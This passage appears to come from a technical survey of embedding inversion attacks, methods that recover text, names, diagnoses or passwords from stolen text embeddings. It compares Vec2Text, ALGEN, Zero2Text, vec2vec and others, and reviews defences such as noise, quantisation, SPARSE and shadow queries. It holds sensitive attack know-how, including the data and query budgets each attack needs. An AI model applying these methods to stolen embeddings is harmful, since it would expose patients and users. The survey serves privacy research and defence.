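Morris and colleagues also tested Vec2Text on notes from MIMIC-III, a research database of critical care records. The public release contains no patient names, so they used a version with fake names in their place, which Lehman, Jain and colleagues had made for *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021). Names appear in the notes of 27,906 of that version's 46,520 patients.

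The test used medical notes that contained a name, cut to 32 tokens and embedded with GTR-base. The inverter was trained on Wikipedia rather than medical records, but it recovered 94.2% of first names, 95.3% of last names and 89.2% of full names. Its first guess, before any corrections, contained the full name in only 10.8% of cases.

Vec2Text recovered only 26% of the notes exactly. When software extracted the medical terms from the originals and the reconstructions, the comparison showed that Vec2Text was best at recovering general words such as "arrived" and "transferred", and worst at specific descriptions such as "posterior" and "hypoxic". Someone who stole the embeddings might therefore learn who had been in hospital more reliably than what was wrong with them.

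The 89% does not apply directly to a real hospital's database, because the names were invented, every note in the test contained one, and whole notes are often much longer than 32 tokens. However, an attacker targeting hospitals could train an inverter on medical text, which was not done in this experiment.

### What other researchers could reproduce

Other groups checked these results because they were so much better than earlier ones. Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems*, found two mistakes in the original experiment. The training data included 50.7% of the Wikipedia passages set aside for testing. The code also left out GTR-base's last layer, so the method inverted a different vector from the one a search system would store.

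Neither mistake changed the results much. After Zhuang and colleagues removed the duplicate passages, the original inverter still recovered 92.2% of a sample exactly. They also trained a new inverter on the correct embeddings for half as long, and it recovered 90.1%.

The share of passages that Vec2Text recovered ranged from about 12% to 64% when Zhuang and colleagues trained it on other embedding models, and fell lower still when they compressed the embeddings. One likely reason for the variation is how a model reduces its hidden states to a single vector. With BERT, an older language model not adapted for search, Vec2Text recovered 11.7% of passages when the embedding was the hidden state of one special token and 51.6% when it was the average over all tokens, though the two versions also used different similarity measures. Zhuang and colleagues suspect that averaging puts information about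 every token directly into the embedding. In models trained for search, switching to the average raised the rate only from 50.0% to 57.9% and did not improve search results. That increase may be noise, since the paper reports both 43.0% and 54.6% for what appears to be the same model.

Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, ran the inverters released by Morris and colleagues rather than training new ones. This tests whether the published models perform as described, but not whether someone else could build them. They reproduced two of the three main results. The inverters exactly recovered 94.0% of the Wikipedia passages, compared with 92.0% in the original paper, and 8.1% of the 81-token passages from ada-002 embeddings, compared with 8.0%.

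Seputis and Langerak could not reproduce the third result. They got 4.8% for ada-002 on 32-token passages, compared with 60.9% in the original paper. The original team never released the inverter it had trained for 32 tokens, so the reproduction had to use the one trained on passages of up to 128 tokens. The lower score therefore leaves the 60.9% unconfirmed but is not evidence against it.

The poor result shows how fragile an inverter can be. Seputis and Langerak conclude that each inverter works best near the length it trained on, though they have no clear explanation for such a large drop. Length can't fully explain it, because the same inverter reconstructed Quora questions half as long almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 95.1. Those questions were complete, whereas the researchers had cut the web passages off at 32 tokens, presumably often in mid-sentence. An inverter trained mostly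 on passages with proper endings might reconstruct truncated ones poorly.

The reproduction had mixed results on texts from other sources. The BLEU scores for Quora questions and complete web passages were within two points of the original scores. The score fell from 80.7 to 57.7 on a set of short news-related texts and from 22.8 to 8.6 on a set of biomedical articles, but rose from 44.9 to 54.8 on climate-related texts. Seputis and Langerak found signs in the original logs that some of the earlier tests had used as few as 90 texts, and perhaps inverters with more training than the released ones.

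In a new experiment, they also tried to recover passwords. Ordinary sentences are fairly predictable, so an inverter might do well on them partly by writing plausible English, but passwords are much less predictable. They took 1,000 passwords from each of three strength levels in a dataset based on a 2015 leak, embedded them, and ran both inverters on the embeddings. The inverter for ada-002 recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, although it had not been trained on any passwords.

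This suggests that embeddings can preserve the exact spelling of strings that mean very little. But predictability clearly helps. The easy passwords were three or four tokens long, and the examples in the paper are mostly a name or a word followed by digits. The inverter nearly always failed on the hard ones, even though they averaged 11 tokens, which is shorter than a Quora question.

The GTR-base inverter recovered none of the passwords. Seputis and Langerak suggest that it may have had too little training data. Its training passages were also all cut to 32 tokens, so a string of three or four tokens may have been too unlike its training text.

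### Newer commercial embeddings

By 2026 many companies had moved to newer embedding models than the two in the original paper. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested Vec2Text on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They trained a new inverter and corrector for each model on the same collection of web passages. For OpenAI's model this took about two and a half days on five GPUs, which a university group can afford.

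They then tried to recover 800 texts in each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long, or roughly a dozen words. The instructions were requests that people might type into a chatbot. A language model produced the paraphrased set by rewording each text in the general set. The table shows the percentage of texts recovered exactly after up to five corrections.

| | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
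|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

GTR-base's exact match rate on Wikipedia text was 92.0% in 2023 and 9.0% in Elaasar and Lopes's study. The embedding model was the same, but the attack and the test had changed greatly, so the gap between the 47.4% and the earlier 92% does not show that embeddings have become safer. Elaasar and Lopes allowed five corrections instead of 50 and did not use beam search, which had more than doubled the rate for GTR-base in 2023. Their inverters had trained on general web passages of up to 128 tokens, while the 2023 inverter had trained on 32-token Wikipedia passages like those in its test. They counted matches more generously, ignoring differences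 in capitalisation and stripping whitespace. They say that their results are not a matched replication of the 92%.

The comparison between the three models is fairer because all of them faced the same attack. OpenAI's model had the highest rate of exact matches in every category, and GTR-base had the lowest. Their vector sizes follow the same order, with 1,536 entries for OpenAI's model, 1,024 for Mistral's and 768 for GTR-base. But the models also differ in many other ways, and on paraphrased instructions GTR-base had a higher BLEU score than Mistral's model (24.4 against 13.8). Elaasar and Lopes conclude that only tests of a single model at several vector sizes could settle whether bigger embeddings leak more.

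The health-related texts were the easiest to recover, but they are questions about health, not records of anyone's illness. They were selected from a public collection of instructions by searching for words such as "patient" and "symptom". Many may follow common patterns, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease. An inverter trained on many examples of a pattern needs to get little more than the name of the disease from the embedding. Rewording the instructions lowered the recovery rate for all three models, which fits this explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

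Code was much harder to recover than prose, as measured by both exact matches and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts in context. Prose always scored above 87 out of 100 on BERTScore, while code scored between 47 and 68. Small errors also matter more in code. In one of the paper's illustrations, which is too short to have come from the test set, a one-line function that adds two numbers comes back with its variables renamed and nothing valid to return. Elaasar and Lopes warn against treating the low scores as a privacy guarantee for code, because they tested only short snippets with one attack.

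They also caution that small differences may be due to chance, because they trained each inverter only once and give no confidence intervals. They note that another attack might rank the three models differently, and that more corrections or a wider search might do better, so the figures are not an upper limit on how much text an attacker could recover.

The study also has no baseline in which the inverter works without the right embedding, so it is hard to tell how much of the 47.4% came from the embedding and how much from patterns the inverter had learned from the questions people usually ask. The 2023 experiments with useless starting guesses suggest that recovery depends mostly on the embedding, but those experiments used GTR-base and Wikipedia passages, which are less formulaic than questions about symptoms.

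Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often names, numbers or other sensitive details survived, which is the most important gap for privacy. A high BERTScore or cosine similarity doesn't show whether they did. Vec2Text recovered 89% of full names from clinical notes, but Elaasar and Lopes report no comparable figure for either commercial model.

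## Recovering text from embeddings with little access to the embedding model

Vec2Text needs a separately trained inverter for each embedding model, and it queries the model with every guess. In *Zero2Text*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 3,144 queries per reconstructed text. Someone with a stolen database may be unable to train an inverter or query the model, either because the model is private or because they don't know which model produced the vectors.

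Newer methods need less access to the embedding model, but they recover much less of the exact wording. Their papers often measure this with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The note that turned "Anna Keller" into "Anna Kessler" would score 92 out of 100, because 11 of its 12 words match. Unrelated texts score above zero because they share words such as "the" and "of".

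### Searching without an inverter

ZSinvert, published in 2025, needs no training on the attacked model, but the attacker must have the exact embedding and be able to embed new texts with the same model. An ordinary language model writes candidate texts, and ZSinvert keeps those whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the target. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) explains that this search first produces a rough draft, which the language model then repeatedly paraphrases and corrects, guided by the same similarity score.

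Unlike Vec2Text's corrector, ZSinvert uses only the similarity score, which may be why it recovers what a text is about better than its exact words.

### A linear map from a few known texts

In *ALGEN*, Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025) train a single inverter for their own embedding model, then translate other models' embeddings into that model's space. Training the inverter took 150,000 public web texts and about three hours on one graphics processor. To learn the translation, the attacker needs some texts paired with their embeddings from the attacked model, which could come from a leak of both.

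Let each row of V be the attacked model's embedding of one known text, and let the same row of A be the attacker's own embedding of it. ALGEN finds the matrix M that brings VM as close as possible to A, by least squares:

M = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀA

Suppose embeddings have only two entries. The attacked model embeds the two known texts as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attacker's model embeds them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). M is then a 90-degree counterclockwise rotation. It maps a stolen embedding (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6), which the attacker can give to the inverter.

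If only the first of the two texts is known, VᵀV has no inverse, and the usual substitute (the pseudoinverse) gives a matrix that maps (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.6). It maps every other stolen embedding onto the line through (0, 1) too, so the only information left about each stolen text is how similar it is to the known one. This casts doubt on the abstract's claim that a single known text is enough for a "partially successful" attack. In the experiments, one known text gave a ROUGE-L score of about 10, compared with 7 for randomly generated embeddings.

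ALGEN recovered text much more accurately when it had more known texts. Chen and colleagues tested it on 200 web texts, and its ROUGE-L score passed 20 with 30 known texts. With 1,000, the score reached 41 for two OpenAI models and 38 for GTR-base. The inverter scored only 54 on embeddings from its own model, so much of the remaining error came from the inverter rather than the translation.

These scores probably overstate how well ALGEN works on other kinds of text. The test texts came from the same web collection as the inverter's training data, and several look like boilerplate that many sites repeat. ALGEN reproduced a standard TripAdvisor notice almost perfectly. In a flight advertisement, it got Mexico right but replaced the city of Hermosillo with Las Vegas. When Chen and colleagues used the same inverter on passages from a search dataset, ROUGE-L for OpenAI's ada-002 was 19. BLEU-2,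 a version of BLEU that compares only single words and word pairs, was 4.6, compared with 28.7 on the web texts.

ALGEN also recovered few specific facts. Even on the web texts, its F1 score for named entities recovered from ada-002 embeddings was 22 overall, 34 for organisations and 14 for dates. It recovered general meaning better, sometimes across languages. For example, it produced the English text "a chemical compound composed of carbon" from the embedding of a French phrase about an organic compound containing only carbon. An attacker would learn the subject from this output, though a metric that compares words would score it near zero.

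Raelijohn and colleagues list ALGEN as needing leaked embeddings but not the matching texts, but the formula requires both. They also assume that the attacker can query the embedding model, which would let the attacker create pairs of texts and embeddings without a leak.

An earlier attack, *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024), trains an imitation of the attacked model on leaked text-embedding pairs, without querying the original. Chen and colleagues say it needs about 8,000 pairs. Raelijohn and colleagues cite a ROUGE-L score of 22 for it on one set of OpenAI embeddings.

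### Learning the map during the attack

Zero2Text starts with no leaked pairs of text and embedding, so the attacker must create them by querying the attacked model. A language model proposes ways to continue an unfinished text, and the attacker embeds each extended text with a local model but sends only some to the attacked model. The attacker uses the returned embeddings to fit a linear map from the local space to the attacked model's space, then estimates the embeddings of the remaining texts with that map. Zero2Text favours texts that are plausible English and whose embeddings are close to the target, giving closeness more weight as the map becomes more accurate.

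The map comes from ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalises large entries:

M = (LᵀL + λI)⁻¹LᵀV

Here L contains the local embeddings of the fragments, V contains the attacked model's embeddings of the same fragments, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty ensures that the inverse exists no matter how few fragments there are. The map only has to be accurate near one text, because all the fragments are attempts at that text.

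Kim and colleagues tested the method on 200 general web passages and 200 biomedical texts. The table shows ROUGE-L scores for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

| | Web passages | Biomedical texts |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text, trained on 1,000 texts | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| ALGEN, 1,000 known texts | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Zero2Text | 25.6 | 25.6 |

Zero2Text did equally well on both kinds of text, which supports the claim that it doesn't need to know the subject in advance. The comparison with Vec2Text is less informative, because Vec2Text normally trains on about five million texts and here it had 1,000, from a different collection. The paper's headline claim of a BLEU-2 score 6.4 times higher is relative to this weakened version. ALGEN's known texts also came from the other collection, which probably explains why it scored so much lower here than in its own paper.

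In one example with a score in this range, the original text describes BACnet as a data communication protocol used mainly in building automation and in the heating and ventilation industry. Zero2Text recovered the name, the subject and the link to building automation, but omitted the heating and ventilation industry and added a claim that BACnet is the most widely used protocol in the building industry. Someone reading only the reconstruction could not tell which of its statements were in the original.

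Zero2Text avoids training but needs many queries. It sent an average of 2,180 fragments to the attacked model for each text, so a database of 10,000 notes would take almost 22 million queries. ALGEN uses the same 1,000 known texts for the whole database.

### Translating embeddings without pairs or queries

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes the least access. The attacker has a collection of embeddings from an unknown model, but can't query that model and has none of the original texts. The attacker knows only that the embeddings represent text in a certain language, and can use a second, different embedding model. The paper's method, vec2vec, translates the unknown model's embeddings into the second model's space.

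This can only work if different models place texts in similar positions relative to each other. Suppose in the known model, texts about pneumonia and flu have a cosine similarity of 0.8, pneumonia and hospital parking 0.4, and flu and hospital parking 0.2. A thief has three unlabelled vectors from another model, with the same three similarities. The vector in both the 0.8 pair and the 0.4 pair must be the one about pneumonia, and the other two can be identified the same way. In practice, the two collections contain different texts and the similarities agree only roughly, so the method has to match overall patterns across many thousands of vectors.

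Vec2vec learns the translation with neural networks that pass each embedding through a shared intermediate space. Other networks learn to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator learns to produce embeddings that they classify as genuine. A translator could meet that goal while turning every medical text's embedding into a convincing embedding of a legal text. Training therefore also requires that a vector translated into the other model's space and back returns to where it started, and that translation preserves the similarities between texts. When Jha and colleagues removed either requirement, the translator almost never found the right text.

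Each vec2vec translator was trained on embeddings of a million passages from each of two models, with no passage in both sets. The passages came from a dataset of questions and Wikipedia answers. The translator then converted embeddings of new passages, and a translation counted as correct if the nearest of 8,192 candidate embeddings from the other model was of the same passage. Across five text models, 82% to 100% of translations were correct, depending on the pair. Three of the five models derive from BERT, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation, so the pairs with different origins are the real test. For those pairs, the range was also 82% to 100%, while untranslated embeddings did no better than chance.

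The average cosine similarity between a translation and the correct embedding ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, but this is a poor measure of how often a translation identifies the right passage. For one pair of models, a simpler matching method reached 0.85 while finding almost none of the right passages. Vec2vec reached 0.87 for the same pair and found 95% of them.

Translation was much less precise on hospital records. For models with different origins, the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the right record in 1% to 60% of cases. Jha and colleagues also tried to guess diagnoses by finding which of 2,673 disease descriptions were closest to each translated vector. At least one of the ten closest descriptions was correct for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% without translation and 76% to 100% with genuine embeddings from a single model. The translated vectors do leak diagnostic information,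 but much less than someone who could query the original model would get.

To recover text, they ran ZSinvert on the translated embeddings of 50 emails from the energy company Enron. GPT-4o judged that up to 80% of the reconstructions leaked information, depending on the pair of models, but a reconstruction only had to reveal something about the original to count. An email with the subject "Enron Bashing on Frontline" was reconstructed as text about a public complaint by employees of "NROn". An email to John about trades became a sentence about future transactions and "John G". These reconstructions reveal topics and the occasional name, but very little of the original wording.

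The hospital and email tests were also easier than a real theft in one respect, because the translators had trained on a million Wikipedia-based embeddings from the supposedly unknown model. A thief with only a hospital's vectors would have to learn the translation from those alone. The number of vectors matters too. In one test, 50,000 embeddings from the unknown model were enough to match 81% of passages, but 10,000 matched only 1%.

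Training also failed often. For two models with different origins, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within a fixed training time. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. An attacker without the original texts could not measure this accuracy and might not know which run had worked.

### Do different models arrange meanings alike?

Vec2vec builds on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and others, 2024), which holds that models' internal representations converge as the models become more capable. Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version, arguing that models trained with the same objective on the same kind of data become similar enough for someone to learn a translation between their representations without any matching examples.

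The best additional evidence comes from *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), which replaces vec2vec's neural networks with a linear map that is close to a rotation. It groups each model's embeddings into clusters, matches the clusters by their similarities to each other, and refines the result. It was at least as accurate as vec2vec with 60,000 embeddings instead of two million, ran on an ordinary processor and was much more stable. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so if a near-rotation is enough to translate between two models' embeddings, the embeddings must already be arranged very similarly. However, Dar assumes that both sets of embeddings come from the same distribution of texts, so part of the similarity may come from the texts rather than the models.

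The similarity also has limits. Jha and colleagues tried translating embeddings between their text models and CLIP, which was trained partly on images. The share of correct matches ranged from 72% for one pair of models to almost none for others.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) finds that models largely agree on which items are related, both among close neighbours and across the whole collection, but agree much less on the distances between them. Earlier comparisons had mixed these two kinds of agreement together. The finding fits vec2vec's results, where the translated vector was usually closest to the right passage but still some way from it. An attacker mainly needs the right neighbours to learn a text's topic, but needs a more precise vector to recover its exact wording.

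*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but rejects the "Platonic" explanation. Huh and others say representations converge on an underlying reality, which they describe as a probability distribution. The paper objects that a distribution is not a representation that others could converge to. The dispute affects what we can infer from alignment about models and the world, but an attacker needs only the alignment, whatever explains it.

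### Identifying the embedding model

Most of these attacks are easier if the attacker knows which embedding model is being used. Raelijohn and colleagues show how an outsider can sometimes identify the model from a search system that returns documents but no vectors or scores. They assume the attacker has a copy of the documents being searched, which is realistic for a public collection, and a list of candidate models that includes the right one.

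The attacker runs the same query on the real system and on a local copy for each candidate, then rules out every candidate that returns a different set of documents. Raelijohn and colleagues compare the sets with the Jaccard index, the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either, and keep only candidates that score 1. For example, two sets of three documents with two in common score 2/4, or 0.5.

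They tested 13 open-weight models on about 7,400 web passages. A language model wrote 7,433 questions about the passages. When the system returned three documents, 1,249 of these questions could each distinguish the real model from all the others, and when it returned five, 4,547 could. An attacker choosing questions at random typically needed only a few. The method also worked on a complete question-answering application, though that test had only three candidate models.

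The attack identifies the embedding model but does not recover any text. Raelijohn and colleagues did not test it on closed models such as OpenAI's, or on systems that split their documents differently from the attacker's copy. Since the documents are public, they worry mainly about the privacy of the people searching, whose questions may mention an illness or a family member.

Their paper also compares what earlier attacks require and concludes that all need either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. The comparison leaves out vec2vec, which needs neither. The table below adds it and gives the main results for each method. The scores can't be used to rank the methods because the tests differed too much.

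| Method | What the attacker needs | Wording recovered | Topics or facts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | Queries, and millions of embedded texts for training | 92% of 32-token passages exactly, at best | 89% of full names in short clinical notes |
| ZSinvert | Queries | Rough paraphrase | Main content of the text |
| Zero2Text | About 2,180 queries per text | ROUGE-L of about 26 for OpenAI models | Subject and some names, mixed with invented details |
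| ALGEN | Up to 1,000 texts with their embeddings | ROUGE-L of 41 on familiar web text, 19 on search passages (ada-002) | Named-entity F1 of 22 (ada-002) |
| Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack | About 8,000 texts with their embeddings | ROUGE-L of 22 on one dataset | Not compared here |
| vec2vec | Tens of thousands of embeddings or more, and a different embedding model | Very little | A correct diagnosis among ten guesses for 9% to 36% of hospital records, for models with different origins |
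| Embedding Inference Attack | Search access, the documents and a list of candidate models | None | The name of the embedding model |

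## Protecting stored embeddings and the data behind them

A hospital that searches its notes by embedding needs vectors that place a note about chest pain near a question about chest pain. It also wants to prevent anyone who steals those vectors from learning who the patient was. These aims conflict because the same vector has to serve both. Most defences rely on search needing less precision than inversion. Search only has to rank the right note above the others, while an attacker reconstructing the note has to distinguish "Anna Keller" from "Anna Kessler".

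### Adding random noise

The simplest defence adds a small random number to every entry of the embedding before storing it. Morris and colleagues tested this in the paper that introduced Vec2Text, using

φ_noisy(x) = φ(x) + λε

Here φ(x) is the original embedding, each entry of ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and λ sets the amount of noise. The measure of search quality is NDCG@10, which scores the ranking of the top ten results and equals 1 for a perfect ranking.

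| Noise level λ | Search quality (NDCG@10) | Reconstruction (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The search scores are averages over the BEIR datasets, and they are low even without noise because the test used only the first 32 tokens of each text. At λ = 0.01, the average search score fell by 2% and the inverter's score fell by 87%. The drop in search score varied by dataset and was 6% on Robust04.

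These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text says that search is unharmed at λ = 0.1 and BLEU falls by only 10%, but the appendix lists those results under λ = 0.001. A search engine using λ = 0.1 would find almost nothing.

A noise level of λ = 0.01 hurts the inverter much more than the search because most of the errors cancel when the search system computes a similarity score. The noise adds a small error to each of the vector's 768 entries, and together these errors move the vector by about 0.01 × √768, or 0.28. To compute the score, the search system multiplies the vector by a query vector, entry by entry, and adds up the results. If the query vector has length 1, the score changes by only about 0.01. At λ = 0.1, the score changes by 0.1 or more, which can easily push an irrelevant note above the right one.

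Seputis and colleagues repeated the experiment on five of the datasets and found the same pattern, with the best results again at a noise level of 0.01. They warn that a defender has to choose this level carefully. Both experiments tested a weak attacker, because the inverter had trained only on clean embeddings. Morris and colleagues acknowledged that one trained on noisy embeddings might do better.

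### Rounding the numbers

Seputis and colleagues also tried quantising the embeddings to 8 bits per entry. For example, if a vector's largest entry is 0.127, this rounds each entry to the nearest 0.001. Unlike added noise, quantisation has no level to tune. They tested two versions with nearly identical results, and the table shows one.

| Dataset | Search quality before | After | BLEU before | After |
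|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 0.281 | 0.281 | 59.1 | 19.0 |
| FiQA | 0.207 | 0.206 | 38.5 | 16.0 |
| NFCorpus | 0.246 | 0.245 | 63.1 | 20.7 |
| Quora | 0.844 | 0.844 | 35.9 | 27.3 |
| SciFact | 0.261 | 0.256 | 56.6 | 24.2 |

Search quality barely changed, but the protection varied by dataset. BLEU fell by about two thirds on ArguAna but by only a quarter on the Quora questions.

It isn't obvious why rounding hurts the inverter this much. Random noise of 0.001 lowered its BLEU score by only a tenth in the earlier test, and rounding moves no entry by more than 0.0005 in the example above. If the vectors contain a few very large entries, the rounding steps would be coarser, which might explain the drop. Otherwise the cause may be the released inverter's fragility rather than lost information. Seputis and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew about the quantisation could train an inverter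 on quantised vectors, but they did not test one.

### An inverter that expects noise

*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed for noisy embeddings. The attacker has stolen embeddings and never sees clean ones, but can collect millions of training pairs by sending texts to the embedding service and getting noisy embeddings back. The attacker also knows that the noise is Gaussian, and either knows its level or estimates it by submitting the same text repeatedly and measuring how much the embeddings differ.

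Vec2Text does badly in this setting because it compares the target with the embedding of its own guess, and both now contain noise. Write z for the target's clean embedding, x̂ for the guess, and ε₁ and ε₂ for the two lots of noise, now including the factor λ. The difference that the corrector receives is

(z + ε₁) − (φ(x̂) + ε₂) = (z − φ(x̂)) + (ε₁ − ε₂)

Only the first bracket on the right contains information about the text. For a 768-entry vector at a noise level of 0.01, the second bracket has a typical length of 0.39, compared with 0.28 for a single noise vector. As the guess improves, the first bracket shrinks but the noise stays the same size, so the corrector ends up responding mostly to noise.

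Wang and colleagues therefore put a denoiser in front of the inverter, a neural network that estimates the clean embedding from the noisy one. Researchers usually train a denoiser by comparing its output with the clean original, which this attacker does not have. A result that the statistician Charles Stein published in 1981 gets around the problem. If y is a noisy vector with d entries, h(y) is the denoiser's output and σ is the noise level, then the following quantity equals the denoiser's squared error on average, although it does not contain the clean vector:

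‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

The divergence, div h(y), measures how strongly the output changes in response to small changes in the input. The formula gives the correct average error in two extreme cases. A denoiser that returns its input unchanged has a divergence of d, so the formula gives dσ², the average squared length of the noise it failed to remove. A denoiser that always returns zero has a divergence of zero, so the formula gives ‖y‖² − dσ², which on average is the squared length of the clean vector it removed. Training the network to minimise the formula's value makes it a good denoiser without any clean examples.

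The full method, DAEI, then trains the denoiser and inverter together so that the denoiser preserves the information needed for inversion. Wang and colleagues tested it on two embedding models at a noise level of 0.01, with texts of up to 32 tokens.

| Attack | GTR-base BLEU | GTR-base token F1 | GTE-base BLEU | GTE-base token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text on clean embeddings, for comparison | 63 | 87 | 44 | 76 |
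| Vec2Text trained on clean embeddings | 13 | 50 | 8 | 32 |
| Vec2Text trained on noisy embeddings | 19 | 58 | 12 | 40 |
| Denoiser, then inverter | 36 | 72 | 27 | 59 |
| DAEI | 49 | 77 | 32 | 63 |

The second row agrees well with the 2023 result, so the noise stops an unprepared attacker. But DAEI recovered over 70% of the BLEU score that Vec2Text gets from clean embeddings, even though the denoiser left most of the noise in place. On GTR-base, the denoiser removed 29% of the squared error and raised the cosine similarity to the clean embedding only from 0.918 to 0.932.

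DAEI also worked on some kinds of text it had not trained on. On a set of medical questions, its BLEU score was 49, compared with 67 for the attack on clean embeddings. On news articles it scored only 8, but the attack on clean embeddings scored only 10.

Noise of this kind is weak protection because it is independent of the text and averages to zero. Embeddings of real text occupy only a small part of the space of possible vectors, and random noise usually pushes a vector out of that part. An attacker with only one noisy vector for each stolen text cannot average the noise away, but can train a network on millions of other noisy vectors to learn what embeddings of real text look like and move the stolen vector back towards them.

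A defender can add more noise, but this also makes search less accurate. At a noise level of 0.02, DAEI's BLEU score on GTR-base was still 40. In a small test on scientific claims, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* that the same noise level lowered GTR-base's search score from 0.243 to 0.206, or 15%.

The paper gives no exact-match rates and doesn't measure how many names survive, so it doesn't show how often a patient could be identified. It also covers only open-weight embedding models. Still, noise at the recommended level does not make an embedding safe to publish.

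### Noise aimed at sensitive words

Gaussian noise is equally strong in every entry of an embedding. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) describes SPARSE, a method that concentrates the noise where it protects words chosen by the data owner, such as names or diseases. SPARSE takes sentences that contain these words, makes copies with the words deleted, and trains a classifier to tell the two sets of embeddings apart using as few entries as possible. It then adds the most noise to the entries the classifier needs.

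SPARSE comes with a guarantee from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much a randomised output can reveal about its input. In the version used for embeddings, the guarantee for any two texts x and x′ is

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ exp(ε · d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

M is the process that produces the noisy embedding, O is any set of possible outputs, and d is the distance between the clean embeddings. Here ε is a privacy setting rather than a noise vector, and a smaller ε means more noise. For example, if ε is 10 and two embeddings are 0.1 apart, any output is at most e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely for one text as for the other. If they are 1 apart, the limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The guarantee therefore hides which of several similar texts someone stored, but not what the text was about. SPARSE measures distance in a stretched version of the embedding space, so its limits differ.

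The values of ε in the experiments are hard to reconcile with the results. Under the paper's recipe, the average length of uniform noise is the number of entries divided by ε. For 768 entries and an ε of 10, that is about 77, which would overwhelm an embedding of length 1. Yet the embeddings in the experiments remained useful, so the noise or the vectors were presumably on a different scale. It is therefore safer to judge the method by its measured results than by ε.

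The table shows those results for GTR-base. Leakage is the percentage of sensitive words that appear in Vec2Text's reconstruction. Usefulness is a score out of 100 for judging sentence similarity on STS12 and for searching financial texts on FiQA.

| Protection | STS12 leakage | STS12 usefulness | FiQA leakage | FiQA usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 74.3 | 77.4 | 33.6 |
| Uniform noise, ε = 10 | 22.3 | 60.7 | 35.2 | 21.7 |
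| SPARSE, ε = 10 | 19.3 | 65.3 | 31.6 | 23.5 |
| SPARSE, ε = 20 | 37.0 | 73.3 | 53.4 | 32.7 |
| Sensitive words removed before embedding | 0 (assumed) | 59.5 | 0 (assumed) | 21.2 |
| Sensitive words replaced by similar ones | 0 (assumed) | 64.5 | 0 (assumed) | 18.4 |

SPARSE did slightly better than uniform noise here. On one other dataset, STS14, it leaked slightly more than uniform noise at the three weakest noise settings. On clinical notes at ε = 10, it reduced the recovery rate for disease names from 70% to 18%, while uniform noise reduced it to 23%.

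Tsai and colleagues conclude from the results at ε = 20 that SPARSE offers a better trade-off than editing the text, but more than 60% of the original leakage remains at that setting. Someone who needs the names gone might prefer editing. On STS12, replacing the sensitive words kept the embeddings almost as useful as SPARSE did at ε = 10, where SPARSE still leaked a fifth of those words. The zero leakage reported for editing is optimistic, because real redaction software misses some names. Editing also prevents anyone from searching for the names it removes. Like SPARSE, it protects only the kinds of information the owner thought to list.

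The attacker in these tests had trained on the noisy embeddings but did not use a denoiser. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, adding a denoiser and joint training raised BLEU from 19 to 49. That experiment used Gaussian noise, so the gain might be different here, but a well-prepared attacker could probably recover more than the leakage figures show. SPARSE is fast, taking about 48 microseconds per embedding after 25 minutes of preparation on 10,000 examples.

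### Storing a different vector

Zhuang and colleagues proposed multiplying every stored vector and every query by the same secret number. This scales all similarity scores equally, so their ranking stays the same, but an inverter receives vectors of a length it was not trained on. Feng and colleagues treat secret scaling as equivalent to no defence, because anyone can undo it by normalising the vectors. For example, if the secret number is 7, the embedding (0.6, 0.8) becomes (4.2, 5.6), which has length 7, and dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8) again.

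The paper's own defence, SHAQ, stores the embeddings of ten "shadow queries" in place of the document's embedding. These are different questions or phrases, written by a language model, that someone might use to find the document. The database stores their embeddings in shuffled order, and the owner keeps a list that links each one to its document. A user's question only has to resemble one of the ten to find the document.

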